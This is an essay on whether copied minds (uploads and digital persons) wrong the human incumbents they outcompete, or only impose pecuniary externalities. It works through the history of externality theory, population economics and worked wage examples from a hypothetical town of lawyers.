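# Is being outcompeted by copied minds a wrong, or only a pecuniary externality?

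## Copied minds and what others could lose to them

A copied mind, or copy, is a person who runs on a computer and was created by duplicating an existing mind. Philosophers and economists have discussed copies for decades, mostly as part of the debate about uploading, the proposed transfer of a human mind from a brain to a computer. Much of that discussion is about whether a copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. A separate dispute is about whether copies would wrong the people they outcompete, or whether those people would merely have faced competition. If a mind can multiply at will, its copies may take over whole trades and push down the pay of those who remain in them.

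An exchange in July 2000 on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people interested in far-off technologies, set out the two positions. The economist Robin Hanson had predicted in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that uploads would copy themselves in great numbers and that wages would fall for both humans and uploads. He did not think the copies would have cause to complain, because by choosing to copy they would show that they preferred many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents give up money and leisure to have children. In *Re: Upload Economics*, Hal Finney (2000) doubted that the choice would show this preference, because an upload can decide to copy itself without considering that doing so lowers other uploads' wages. He compared a thousand copies who earn a million dollars each with a million copies who earn a thousand dollars each. Every one of them might prefer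 the first arrangement, yet each might also be willing to make one or two copies, perhaps because a third party pays for it, and enough such decisions would produce the second.

Both groups in Finney's example earn a billion dollars in total, so the copies as a group gain nothing from the 999,000 additional workers. Any gain goes to whoever buys their work. Finney asked whether the riches that Hanson promised to ordinary humans were simply value transferred from the copies.

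In *Re: Upload Economics*, Hanson (2000) replied that anyone who makes a better product hurts competitors. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect on outsiders that works only through prices, so that one party's loss is another's gain. Hanson argued that it leaves no net loss in a competitive market, and that an additional worker, like an additional child, is a net benefit. He therefore claimed that some redistribution exists under which "every creature, upload or not, is better off by allowing uploads."

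Robert Bradbury (2000), another member of the list, objected in *Re: Upload Economics* that people do not expect to compete with their own children, and would want a large return before they accepted copying that pushed them out of the market. On 17 July Hanson argued that competition allows some groups to lose, but that in the simplest standard models the winners gain more than the losers lose. So if one could identify how much each person had won or lost, one could arrange transfers that left everyone ahead. He conceded that people typically do not arrange such transfers, though taxes and court settlements sometimes have that effect, and he advised individuals to protect themselves by diversifying their assets.

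The possibility of redistribution doesn't help a lawyer who has lost her practice if the redistribution never happens. Someone who owns little besides the ability to work also has little to diversify, unless there is a market for shares of future wages, which Hanson suggested in a 1994 essay. He also proposed taxing uploads and copies and giving the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose, but warned that political systems have often failed to find such bargains.

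Finney's own worry may have a partial remedy that needs no government. Hanson had noted in 1994 that some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, so that no single copy is free to add more. A lineage, meaning all the copies that descend from one mind, could keep up its own wages that way if it had a trade to itself, but it could do nothing about a rival lineage in the same trade. It would also have no reason to spare the incumbents, the people who already held the jobs, market share or audience when the copies arrived. Finney had raised the incumbents' case a day earlier, when he predicted that people who faced replacement would vote to restrict uploads. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, answered again that most people would benefit if they held wealth other than their own wage.

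### How a mind could multiply

To make one of Hanson's uploads, technicians would take a brain apart, record its small units, their states and the connections between them, and run the resulting model on a computer. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would not meet that definition. It might imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one.

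Nobody has emulated a human mind. The largest brain map to date, described in *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), covers the nervous system of a male fruit fly and has about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, and modelling them remains out of reach. Even the fly's wiring map lacks much of what a working model needs, such as the exact strength and delay of each connection. When videos of virtual flies playing computer games spread in September 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explained that no one had uploaded a fly.

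A copied mind need not start from a brain, however. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first actual case to be an AI system built by machine learning. Their median estimate was a 50% chance of such a system by 2050. Assuming the first one arrived by 2040, they expected the combined welfare capacity of all such minds to match that of a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already took the subject seriously. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates that there will be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, but counts systems by outward traits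 such as agency and a stable personality, so the figure is not a forecast of persons. Shiller also notes that individuals are hard to count when a system can be cloned or forked.

Parents wait nine months for a baby and about two decades more for a trained adult, but a copied mind, however the original came about, would be ready to work at once, with the original's profession already learned. Hanson argued, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2009), that wages rose because economies grew faster than anyone could produce well-trained people. Copying would remove that limit on the supply of trained workers. It would also allow a kind of selection that parents cannot practise. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, describes how a person could make hundreds of copies to try different ways of learning a skill, then keep the most successful one and multiply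 it.

In a 1994 essay, Hanson considers an upload who practises contract law and is indifferent to whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start from scratch while she kept her job, spouse and paintings. She may well agree if she thinks the copy's wages, together with any starting wealth, would support a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even start in debt, with a loan for its own hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until the wage in contract law has dropped to about the lowest that any such lawyer will accept. It would make little difference if most uploads refused to reason this way, because a few willing ones are enough, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep wages high.

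The copier is whoever decides to make the copy. It may be the mind itself, as in this example, or an owner or a firm. Hanson told the list in July 2000 that he expected most of the first uploads to be corporate projects, because running them would become profitable well before most individuals could afford to upload themselves.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, philosophers then at Oxford, give a more general account of why digital minds could become numerous. They note that computers can easily copy software exactly, and that manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn back its cost. Population changes that would take humans centuries could therefore happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Growth would continue until it reached some other limit, and by then wages might have fallen to the cost of running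 a machine. That could perhaps support a digital mind, but it might not cover a human's food and housing.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that reproductive freedom could survive cheap mass reproduction unchanged. They ask what would happen if humans could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably limit this, for instance by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that freedom of reproduction would require "adaptation", and compare this to campaign finance laws that restrict how billionaires may use their freedom of speech. They name three dangers: copiers could manufacture voters, exhaust a universal safety net, or create minds whose lives go badly. They do not list lower wages for incumbents, so anyone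 who wants to restrict copying on behalf of the people it outcompetes needs a further argument.

### Market share, wages and cultural influence

Market share is one of three kinds of thing that incumbents stand to lose. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, asks what would happen if Google had a million AI equivalents of its most gifted engineers, with their judgment and tacit knowledge intact. A small software company that relied on being cleverer than its larger rivals could lose most of its customers to such a workforce, even if no one copied its code or lied about its products.

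Wages can fall even for people who keep their jobs. A human contract lawyer might keep all her clients and still have to cut her fees to match what Hanson's copies charge. Hanson expected many contract lawyers to lose their positions even as the total number rose, with copies of one person making up a large fraction of the profession.

The loss of cultural influence is harder to measure in money. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises the possibility that, if AI systems could hold copyright as legal persons, a single company might create hundreds of them, each producing works far faster than any human author. A novelist whose readers switched to those works would lose royalties, a loss of income like the lawyer's. But a poet who gives her poems away could also lose her readers, without any change in prices.

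### Being worse off, being harmed and being wronged

Whether an incumbent is worse off can depend on what her situation is compared with. Suppose a lawyer's income from work and savings is $100,000 when the copies arrive and $110,000 ten years later, but would have reached $150,000 without the copies. She is $10,000 a year better off than when the copies arrived, but $40,000 a year worse off than she would have been without them. Cases like hers could be common if, as Hanson expects, copying raises total wealth but lowers pay.

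Philosophers disagree about whether a loss is enough to count as a harm. On the comparative account, one of the standard views that Unruh sets out to replace in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, a person suffers a harm if and only if she is worse off. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg drew a narrower line. He wrote that nature or bad luck can block a person's interests but only human beings can invade them, and that in the usual legal sense a person suffers harm only when someone has invaded an interest of hers. An earthquake that wrecks the lawyer's office is a disaster for her but does not harm her in that sense. Copying, unlike an earthquake, is something that somebody does, but it is much less clear whether a fall in the going rate for contracts invades anyone's interests or is more like a natural misfortune. This matters because John Stuart Mill's harm principle permits society to coerce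 a competent adult only to prevent harm to others.

A wrong is an act that breaches a duty owed to the person wronged. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* treats wronging as a relation between two parties and examines cases in which the victim comes to no harm. A stock example is a stranger who enters a house, takes a nap and leaves everything as he found it. A thief who duplicated the lawyer's stored mind without her consent would likewise wrong her, even if the copy never took a client. People can also lose out without being wronged. When two people apply for one job, the successful applicant leaves the other worse off, perhaps badly, but breaches no duty by accepting it. An incumbent who can show that copies have ruined her has therefore shown a loss, and on some accounts a harm, but to show a wrong she would also have to identify a duty that the copier owed her.

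### Why it matters that copies are persons

From here on, this report assumes that copies are persons, who can work, own things and suffer harm, because the arguments over copying are hardest in that case. Current law does not treat copies as persons, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that digital people would by default have no legally protected rights. There is a case, though, for letting them hold property, make contracts and sue humans for injuries. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or a further instance of the old one. The answer makes little difference to the incumbent, who faces the same number of competitors either way. But being treated as separate persons matters to the copies, because their memories and fortunes diverge from the moment of duplication and each can lose a job that the others keep.

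If copies are not persons, the case is ordinary automation. The lawyer loses just as much, but the gains go to the copies' owners, their lenders and the clients who pay less. A ban on copying would cost those people money, but it would not deprive any copy of a livelihood or a life worth living, because copies would have no interests to weigh against the lawyer's. Hanson's proposed tax would then be a tax on capital for the benefit of displaced workers. Hanson admits in a footnote that if each copy counts as a person, the tax is one on the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich.

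## Pecuniary and technological externalities, with a worked wage example

When Hanson told Finney that lower wages for uploads involve no net loss, he relied on a distinction that economists took more than thirty years to work out. It began with the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, who in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) compared an investment's return to the investor with its return to society as a whole. The two differ when a business, in serving its customers, also helps or hurts other people without being paid for the help or paying for the harm. For example, smoke from a factory in a large town dirties washing, spoils vegetables and damages buildings. The factory owner pays for none of this, so he spends less on preventing smoke than would be best for the town. Pigou thought governments could correct such cases with taxes, or with subsidies where the side effect is a benefit.

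Pigou did not put every loss to an outsider in this category. He rejected some writers' view that whoever introduces a better way of making something should count the fall in the value of competitors' old equipment as a cost to society. On that view, railway companies should have compensated the canals, and a town could refuse to license motor buses in order to protect its trams. Pigou called this a fallacy, because buyers gain whatever the old producers lose through a lower price. He saw that this is less obvious when the old producers lose their customers altogether. Suppose a canal company charges 10 to carry a load, of which 6 covers its running costs. A railway can take the load only by charging less than 6, since at any higher price the canal company would do better to match the offer. The canal company loses the 4 it had left after running costs, and the customer saves more than 4.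 A lawyer undersold by copied minds is in much the same position as the canal company.

Pigou did not apply this reasoning consistently. *External Economies And Diseconomies*, an encyclopedia article, illustrates his mistake with an industry that employs 100,000 workers at $10 each, with each worker making one unit. To attract another 1,000 workers, the industry has to raise everyone's wage to $10.50. Its wage bill rises by $60,500, or $60.50 for each additional unit. By Pigou's reasoning, the full $60.50 is a cost to society, and such industries should be taxed to hold them back. But $50 of it is a raise for the existing workers. The real cost of the additional unit is $10.50, the value of what the new worker would otherwise have produced in another industry. Dennis Robertson and Frank Knight corrected Pigou's mistake in 1924.

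Knight also explained the cases in which Pigou was right that something had gone wrong. Pigou had described two roads between the same places, a good one that was too narrow for its traffic and a bad one that was half empty, and had proposed a tax on the good road. As Medema (2020) recounts in *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?*, a history of the idea, Knight replied that a private owner of the good road would charge for it, with the same result as the tax. On this view, congestion is a problem because drivers use up something scarce that nobody owns. That isn't true of a lawyer's working time, which she owns and sells.

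Jacob Viner named the two kinds of effect in a paper on cost curves, which he read to an economists' society in Vienna in September 1930 and published the next year (Gehrke 2019, *Three outstanding NOeG presentations*). A pecuniary effect changes what firms in a growing industry pay for labour or materials, while a technological effect changes how much they can produce with them. Viner later gave grazing, hunting and fishing as examples of the technological kind, because people overuse the land or the sea when nobody charges them rent. One more fishing boat leaves fewer fish for the other boats, whatever happens to the price of fish.

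In 1952 James Meade wrote the technological kind down as an equation. His example was a beekeeper whose bees feed on a neighbour's apple blossom:

x₁ = H₁(l₁, c₁, x₂)

Here x₁ is the output of honey, and l₁ and c₁ are the labour and capital that the beekeeper pays for. The output of apples, x₂, also affects how much honey there is, but it costs the beekeeper nothing. Meade called this an unpaid factor. He separated it from what he called atmosphere, as when a forest brings rain to the wheat farms around it:

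x₁ = H₁(l₁, c₁) A(x₂)

The rain that forests bring raises the yield of every farm in the district, and an additional farm doesn't reduce the rain the others get, whereas additional bees must share the same blossom. This difference affects who pays for the remedy. Meade calculated that a tax on beekeepers would raise exactly enough to subsidise the apple growers, but that a subsidy for forests would have to come from general taxation.

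Neither equation contains a price, which gives a simple way to sort the effects of copying. If copies drive down the fee for a contract, a human lawyer can still draft as many contracts in a day as before, but she could not draft as many if heat from the copies' computers made her office too hot to work in.

Tibor Scitovsky generalised Meade's idea in 1954. He attributed the problem to what he called direct interdependence, meaning any effect people have on one another outside the market. Without it, he held, a competitive economy reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, where nobody can become better off unless someone else becomes worse off. He counted four kinds of direct interdependence. One person's satisfaction may depend on other people's, a firm may annoy its neighbours with smoke or noise, an invention may be free for anyone to use, and one firm's production may help or hinder another's.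 He thought only the first was clearly important, since regulations dealt with the second and patents with the third, and he could find few examples of the fourth outside farming.

The first kind is easy to overlook in the case of copies. Pigou described a motorist who loves having the latest car and loses nearly all pleasure in it once someone invents a better one. A lawyer who took pride in being the best in town could suffer a similar loss when better copies arrived, even if her fees did not fall, and no buyer would gain what she lost.

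Economists now often define an externality as a missing market. *On the definition of externality as a missing market* (Berta 2017) traces this definition to Kenneth Arrow's 1969 work. The apple grower would earn the full value of the blossom if there were a market for it. Such a market often exists. Medema notes that beekeepers and orchard owners have signed many contracts of this kind, though Meade apparently didn't know about them.

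### Why price effects cancel and pollution does not

Both kinds of externality fit a general formula that Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, takes from earlier economists:

∂wᵢ/∂yⱼ ≠ 0

An externality occurs when a change in some activity y, which person j controls, changes the welfare w of another person i. A copier who adds a lawyer to the market affects the other lawyers in this way, and Endörfer's imaginary drug company affects villagers in this way when it dumps toxic waste in the river they drink from. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at what happens to everyone else.

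If a lawyer's fee for a contract drops from $500 to $400, she gets $100 less and her client pays $100 less. The price change by itself transfers $100 from her to the client without reducing their combined wealth.

The number of contracts will usually change as well, because there are now more lawyers. But in a competitive market, a firm hires until one more worker would add only as much revenue as they cost. A single newcomer is therefore paid about as much as they add, so everyone else's combined income stays about the same. Other workers may lose income, but employers or customers gain the same amount.

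For the outcome to be efficient, the market must also be complete, meaning that everything people care about has a price. People then pay the full cost of what they use, and no exchange remains that would benefit both sides. Such an economy is Pareto efficient both before and after the newcomer arrives. Endörfer notes that this does not make the second situation better than the first. The two cannot be ranked by the Pareto standard, because some people do better in one and some in the other. Real markets are less complete than this. For example, hardly anyone can buy insurance against a fall in their wages.

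The villagers' liver damage from the waste in the river, by contrast, is not a payment to anyone. The company saves what it would have spent on treating the waste, but that saving may be a small fraction of the damage. Because the company pays nothing to use the river, it has no financial reason to compare the two, and it will make more of the drug and dump more waste than it would if it had to pay.

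### Three hundred copies join a hundred lawyers

Suppose a town has 100 human contract lawyers and a fixed stock of offices and equipment owned by a separate group of people. If n lawyers work there, they produce 100√n units of work, and each unit sells for 1. Because additional lawyers have to share the same equipment, doubling output takes four times as many lawyers.

The 100 incumbents produce 100 × √100, or 1,000. The wage equals what one more lawyer would add, which for this formula is 50/√n, or 5. The incumbents therefore earn 500 in total, and the owners keep the other 500. Then 300 equally skilled copies arrive. Output rises to 100 × √400, or 2,000, and the wage falls to 50/√400, or 2.50.

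| | Before | With 300 copies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 2,000 | +1,000 |
| Wage per worker | 5 | 2.50 | −2.50 |
| Incumbents' total wages | 500 | 250 | −250 |
| Copies' total wages | 0 | 750 | +750 |
| Owners' income | 500 | 1,000 | +500 |

Half of the owners' gain of 500 comes from paying each of the 100 incumbents 2.50 less than before. The other half comes from the copies, who add 1,000 to output but earn 750. The first copy adds almost 5 and the last about 2.50, but they all earn 2.50 because an employer has no reason to pay one copy more when another can be hired at that wage.

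The owners could therefore give the incumbents the 250 they lost and still be 250 ahead. The incumbents would be back at 500, and the copies would keep their 750. So in a market this simple, Hanson was right that some redistribution leaves everyone better off, or at least no worse off. This result doesn't depend on counting the copies' earnings as a benefit, so it holds even for someone who thinks that creating a new person with an income does nothing to improve the world. People have long disagreed about that view in debates about having children.

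The wage falls this steeply because the example assumes that equipment is fixed. If the owners later acquired four times as much equipment, and doubling both lawyers and equipment always doubled output, the wage would return to 5. But the copies could multiply again in the meantime, probably faster than anyone could build offices.

### The same copies with waste heat

Now suppose that the copies' computers release their heat into a river, free of charge, and that it kills 200 worth of fish at a farm downstream. The copies then add 800 to the town's total output instead of 1,000. The fall in the wage moved 250 from the incumbents to the owners, but the fish farmer's 200 is destroyed, and nobody pays less for fish or labour as a result. Whoever runs the computers saves the price of a cooling system, but that might be only 5, and it is unrelated to the value of the fish. The owners could still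 compensate both the incumbents and the fish farmer in full, but they would have only 50 of their gain left.

The heat also leads to too many copies. Suppose that each copy uses electricity and hardware worth 2, and that all copies contribute equally to the damage to the fish, about 0.67 each. The last copy adds 2.50 to output, so making it is profitable. But its full cost is 2.67, so the town as a whole would be better off without it. If copiers had to pay 0.67 for the heat from each copy, they would stop after about 250.

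Charging copiers for the fall in wages in the same way would be a mistake. The last copy lowers everyone's wage slightly, which costs the other 399 workers about 1.25 in total. A copier who had to pay that 1.25 on top of the running cost of 2 would not make the copy. Leaving the heat aside, the town would then lose 0.50, because the copy would have added 2.50 and used up 2. The 1.25 would have moved from the workers to the owners, so counting it as a cost to the town repeats Pigou's error about the growing industry.

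Most economists draw this conclusion about price effects in general. Holcombe and Sobel (2001), in *Public Policy Toward Pecuniary Externalities*, argue that pecuniary externalities, unlike technological ones, do not misallocate resources, and that markets could not work efficiently without them. A lower wage in contract law, for instance, gives the next student a reason to train for something else. They add that the political process does not distinguish between the two kinds, and that governments misallocate resources when they try to prevent the pecuniary kind.

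Efficiency does not settle who should pay, even for the heat. The encyclopedia article explains why with an argument by Ronald Coase (1960) and the example of a railway whose sparks burn 0.5 cents' worth of crops per ton-mile of freight. If those crops cost the farmers 0.4 cents to grow, the railway can pay them 0.1 cents to leave the land beside the track unplanted, which leaves them as well off as if the railway did not exist. Similarly, a fish farmer who spends 160 to raise fish worth 200 might accept 40 to close the farm. He would also close it if the copiers owed him nothing, because he would be spending 160 on fish that die. The town produces the same amount either way, and the only difference is whether he gets the 40.

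### Possible and actual compensation

If the owners pay the incumbents their 250, and there is no heat, the arrival of the copies is a Pareto improvement for the people who were there before, because some of them gain and none lose. If the owners keep the whole 1,000, it passes only the weaker Kaldor-Hicks test, which Hanson relied on. That test requires that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

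Suppose a human lawyer in this town needs 3 to cover food and rent. She could live on the old wage, but she cannot live on 2.50. Raising all 100 incumbents to 3 would take only 50 of the owners' additional 500. The economy is equally efficient whether the owners keep that 50 or hand it over, provided the transfer does not change what people produce. In practice it might, because the owners may respond to a tax by building less equipment in future, even though they cannot withdraw what is already there.

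According to Medema, Pigou accepted that damage to other parts of people's welfare could outweigh a gain in national income, particularly when the gain came at the expense of workers and the poor. He also considered the objection that fewer people will build expensive plants if new inventions can wipe out their earnings at short notice. The same objection applies to years of training, such as a law degree, which are a similar investment. Pigou conceded the objection but thought that protecting old methods would do more damage, because people are more likely to discover further improvements when they can watch the best methods in use.

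Compensation would avoid that damage, since the copies would keep working. But if a government promised to compensate every loss in full, students would have little reason to avoid the trades that copies were about to enter.

The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow states the economists' position in *Out of Market, Out of Mind* (2026). He criticises the idea that antitrust law should count the losses in one market and ignore the benefits in others, and argues that "healthy economic activity routinely leaves some suppliers and customers worse off". For example, as people left farming for manufacturing and services, wages and business fell in the towns they came from, and when one of the last two general stores closed, the other became a monopoly. Kaplow acknowledges that this often meant great hardship for many of those who left and for those who stayed. He thinks governments should respond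 mainly with a safety net, retraining and better information, and that competition policy should not hinder people from moving. He applies the same logic to people who enter the labour market for the first time and go where pay is highest, as copies presumably would.

Many people who left farms could expect better pay in factories. An incumbent lawyer may have no comparable job to move to, because copies of the best accountants and engineers could arrive at the same time as copies of the best lawyers. Retraining would then help her much less than it helped earlier generations, and she would depend on the safety net or on whatever the owners agreed or were required to pay.

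## When the new competitor is a new person

The arithmetic would have been the same if the 300 copies who joined the town's lawyers had been 300 lawyers from the next town. But unlike a migrant, who exists whether or not she moves, a copy exists only because somebody made it. Economists who study population growth face the same complication with children. Hanson told Finney that he could be confident about uploads because he was only applying that research, which he called a "trivial" step, and he recommended the economist Steven Landsburg's popular books as an accessible summary. Under certain conditions, the research on population growth supports Hanson about wages, but it goes against him wherever people receive equal payments per head.

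### What a child takes from other people

The economist David Friedman set out the basic argument in *Laissez-faire in population* (Population Council, 1972). He was answering people worried about overpopulation, who held that each additional child crowds the world and so imposes a cost on everyone else. As he later put it in *An Externality Exercise*, no child arrives with "a deed to his per capita share of the world's resources". Where resources have private owners, the child gets them only if he or his parents offer something of at least equal value. In the same way, a copy who needs an office has to rent one, and the landlord will accept only if he prefers the rent to the office.

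Friedman did not think this covered everything. A child might pollute the air, commit crimes, or vote for redistribution in his own favour. He might also cure a disease, write a good book, or help pay off the national debt. When Friedman tried to add up these effects, he could not tell whether the total was positive or negative, and so whether governments should tax or subsidise births.

The argument leaves the number of children to parents, so it matters whether parents respond to costs. In a passage that Econlib (2011) quotes, Friedman pointed out that children had become more expensive over the long term. They worked less on farms, their schooling cost more, their mothers gave up better jobs to raise them, and fewer of them supported their parents in old age. Families became smaller, as one would expect. Copiers probably respond to costs at least as well as parents do, particularly if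 they are firms. But a copy can start earning on its first day, so costs will do little to discourage copying until wages fall close to the price of running a computer.

Landsburg (2022), in *The People Paradox*, adds that much of what a child receives comes at the expense of its siblings. If he had not been born, he writes, his two sisters would have had a lot more, but strangers would not have gained. His parents cared about all three children and still thought having him was worth it. He also imagines two families, the Hatfields and the McCoys, with an acre of land each. The Hatfields keep their numbers constant while the McCoys double theirs every generation, so after three generations a McCoy has an eighth as much land as a Hatfield. Landsburg sees no social problem in this, because each family got what it chose.

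A lineage that divides its savings among its own copies is in the McCoys' position. But the Hatfields live off their land. If they owned none and worked for a third family, the McCoys' children would compete with them for jobs, and the Hatfields' wages would fall through no choice of their own. Supply Side Liberal's *Steven Landsburg, Using Utilitarian Reasoning, Upholds the Right to Bear Children* sets another of Landsburg's books against Mill's harsher view of large families. In that book, Landsburg replies that such price changes also help the people on the other side of the bargain.

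Landsburg guesses that most children do other people more good than harm, mainly because people have ideas that others can use. This may be less true of copies. A thousand copies of a great inventor could benefit everyone else a great deal, but 300 copies of one contract lawyer would probably have many of the same ideas.

### What governments and taxpayers gain or lose

In *Can a couple's fertility behavior impose costs on society at large?* (National Academies Press, 1986), the US National Research Council concluded that childbearing causes at least pecuniary externalities. Faster population growth tends to lower wages and raise the return on land and capital. Families with a lot of land or capital therefore gain when other families have many children, and families who live mainly on wages lose.

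The council also listed technological externalities, which it called true externalities. A larger population puts more pressure on forests, fisheries and other resources that nobody controls. It also crowds roads and water systems, although up to a point it spreads the cost of building them over more people. Where the state pays for schools, a new child costs taxpayers money, some of which the child later repays in taxes. A child who grows up to pay into a state pension system also helps to support other people's parents.

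A copy of a trained lawyer would need no school and could pay taxes at once, so on these items taxpayers would do better from copies than from children. Another item on the council's list, however, would count against copying. If people care about poverty or inequality in their society, a fall in wages affects them directly, and higher fertility has a true external cost. By that reasoning, a wage cut is not only a transfer from the lawyer to her clients, because it also distresses third parties. But almost any change distresses somebody, so a government that counted every such reaction could find a reason to forbid nearly all competition.

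The council thought the total effect was probably negative in most developing countries, but said the available data and theory could not establish its size and gave no support for drastic restrictions on childbearing. Lee and Miller (1990), in *Population Policy and Externalities to Childbearing*, attempted to measure four kinds of effect:

| Effect of an additional child on other people | Lee and Miller's finding |
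|---|---|
| Public health care, education and pensions | Large gain in industrial welfare states, small loss in poorer countries |
| Sharing the cost of public goods | Sizable gain in both |
| Other government spending | Considerable loss |
| Smaller shares of publicly owned minerals | Enormous loss in some countries, little effect in others |

Lee and Miller left out wages because they excluded effects that pass through markets. The worst losses they found came from wealth that a population owns in common, of which every newcomer gets a share without paying.

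### Comparing worlds that contain different people

The Pareto test requires comparing how well off each person is in two outcomes. *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2006) gives a simple case where this is impossible. In one world two people consume one unit each, and in the other only one of them exists and consumes two. Nobody can say whether the missing person is better or worse off in the second world, so the ordinary Pareto test cannot rank the two worlds.

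They propose two replacements. Let uᵢ be the welfare of person i in the present arrangement and u′ᵢ that person's welfare in some feasible alternative. The present arrangement is inefficient if an alternative exists with

u′ᵢ ≥ uᵢ for every person i who counts, and u′ᵢ > uᵢ for at least one of them.

A-efficiency ("A" for alive) counts only the people who exist in both arrangements. P-efficiency ("P" for population) counts everyone who could exist, so it requires assigning a level of welfare to people who are never born. If any life is assumed to be better than none, a population can never be too large by this standard, since removing anyone makes that person worse off. A-efficiency needs no such assumption, because a possible child counts only through the feelings of people who exist anyway, such as parents who want one.

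An example from Golosov and colleagues shows how much both tests leave undecided. A parent has 100 units to spend, each child costs 24, and the parent's welfare is the sum of the square roots of what the parent and each child consume. The parent could equally be a mind deciding how many copies to make. With two children, 52 units remain, and splitting them equally among the three gives the parent a welfare of about 12.5. With one child, the parent and child each get 38, and the parent's welfare is 12.3. The parent prefers two children, but the first child prefers to be the only one. To add a second child without hurting the first, the parent would have to keep the first child's share at 38. That would leave 7 each for the parent and the second child and lower the parent's welfare to 11.5. Neither family size can replace the other without hurting someone who exists in both cases, so both are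 A-efficient.

In the lawyers' town, only the 100 incumbents and the owners exist with or without the copies. The owners could compensate the incumbents for their loss of 250 and still be ahead, so the town without copies is A-inefficient. If any life is better than none, the town without copies is also P-inefficient, because the copies gain too.

It is clear which children exist in both arrangements, but with copies the answer depends on whether a copy is a new person or a further instance of the old one, which Shulman and Bostrom left open. If it is a further instance, someone who makes a copy that lives badly has made their own life worse in part, and the A-test has to count that.

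### Why crowding alone leaves the population efficient

Golosov and colleagues then ask when people's free choices about children lead to an efficient population. They divide everyone into dynasties, each made up of one person alive at the start and all of that person's possible descendants. A dynasty is close to what this report calls a lineage. They prove that the outcome is efficient, in both senses, if three conditions hold:

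- Each dynasty decides efficiently, so that it could not make one of its members better off without hurting another or spending more.
- All dynasties trade at the same prices, which none of them can influence.
- No dynasty affects another except through those prices.

The proof follows the usual argument that competitive markets are efficient. Suppose an alternative made at least one dynasty better off and none worse off. At current prices, a dynasty that gained would have to spend more than it has, since otherwise it would already have chosen the alternative. No dynasty could spend less without being worse off. The alternative would therefore cost more than the total value of what the economy can supply, so it is impossible.

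Golosov and colleagues apply this result to the common argument that scarce land makes large families a burden on others. In their example, firms combine a fixed amount of land with labour, and the original inhabitants sell the land to the firms. When the population grows, land becomes more expensive and wages fall, so a parent who has another child lowers the wages of everyone's children. But all three conditions can still hold, in which case the number of children is efficient. They compare a birth to an existing person's decision to work longer hours, which also adds to the supply of labour and lowers wages.

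This is the support Hanson needed. Economists do not usually say that a lawyer who works weekends should compensate other lawyers, and the efficiency argument gives no more reason to charge someone who adds a copy. The argument also doesn't depend on how much people want children. But Golosov and colleagues say that their tests cannot be used to choose among the many efficient outcomes, so an incumbent on a wage of 2.50 may still have a complaint about distribution even if the town is efficient.

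### Would copying meet the conditions?

Whether a lineage decides efficiently depends partly on how much its members agree. Golosov and colleagues give an example in which a parent decides not to have a child because the parent expects the child to spend everything on drugs. Both would be better off if the child existed and bought food instead. They show that decisions are efficient if parents care about their descendants in the right way, or if they can control everything their descendants do. A copy starts with the original's values, so the two may agree more closely than a parent and child, at least until their lives diverge.

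A firm that makes copies for profit may not care about them at all. But if it owns them and can dictate what they do, it could still meet the condition, because the result then does not depend on anyone's preferences. Slavery could therefore meet the condition, so an efficient number of copies is no evidence that anyone has treated them decently.

The condition about prices is more doubtful. Hanson expected copies of one person to make up a large fraction of a profession, and a lineage of that size could influence the going wage. Like a monopolist, it would then have a reason to make fewer copies than would be efficient. That would be a market failure, but incumbents would benefit because their wages would stay higher.

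Missing markets can lead to the opposite mistake. Golosov and colleagues note that people who cannot buy an annuity, an income that lasts for life, may have more children to support them in old age. Incumbents who cannot insure their wages against the arrival of copies also lack a market that the proof assumes exists.

Copying clearly fails the condition about effects between dynasties if nobody pays for the heat from the copies' computers. A tax on the heat may not be enough to fix this. In a similar model with pollution, Golosov and colleagues found that a tax on production made the outcome P-efficient, but people still had too many children by the A-test, so a tax on children was needed as well. This has to do with where the tax revenue goes, which also leads to a much larger problem with copies.

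### When every copy receives an equal share

Suppose 100 people share a fixed fund of 1,000 equally, so each receives 10. The fund might come from oil or a pollution tax. If 300 copies join on equal terms, each share falls to 2.50. The incumbents lose 750 in total and the copies receive 750. This resembles the fall in wages in that one side's loss is the other's gain.

In the labour market, the last copy received 2.50 because it added about that much to output, whereas the last copy to join the fund receives 2.50 without adding anything to it. If running a copy costs 2, someone could profit by making one that does no work. More copies would follow until the fund had 500 claimants and each share was worth 2. Running the 400 copies would then use up 800 of the 1,000, leaving 200 for the 100 incumbents. Viner described this kind of overuse in open fisheries.

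Friedman said that no child is born with a deed to a share of resources, but a copy entitled to an equal share of the fund does start life with one. The incumbents would gladly pay copiers to stop, so the outcome is A-inefficient, meaning inefficient when we count only the people who exist either way. It may still be P-efficient, which also takes the copies' interests into account, if they have lives worth living, because stopping would deprive them of those lives.

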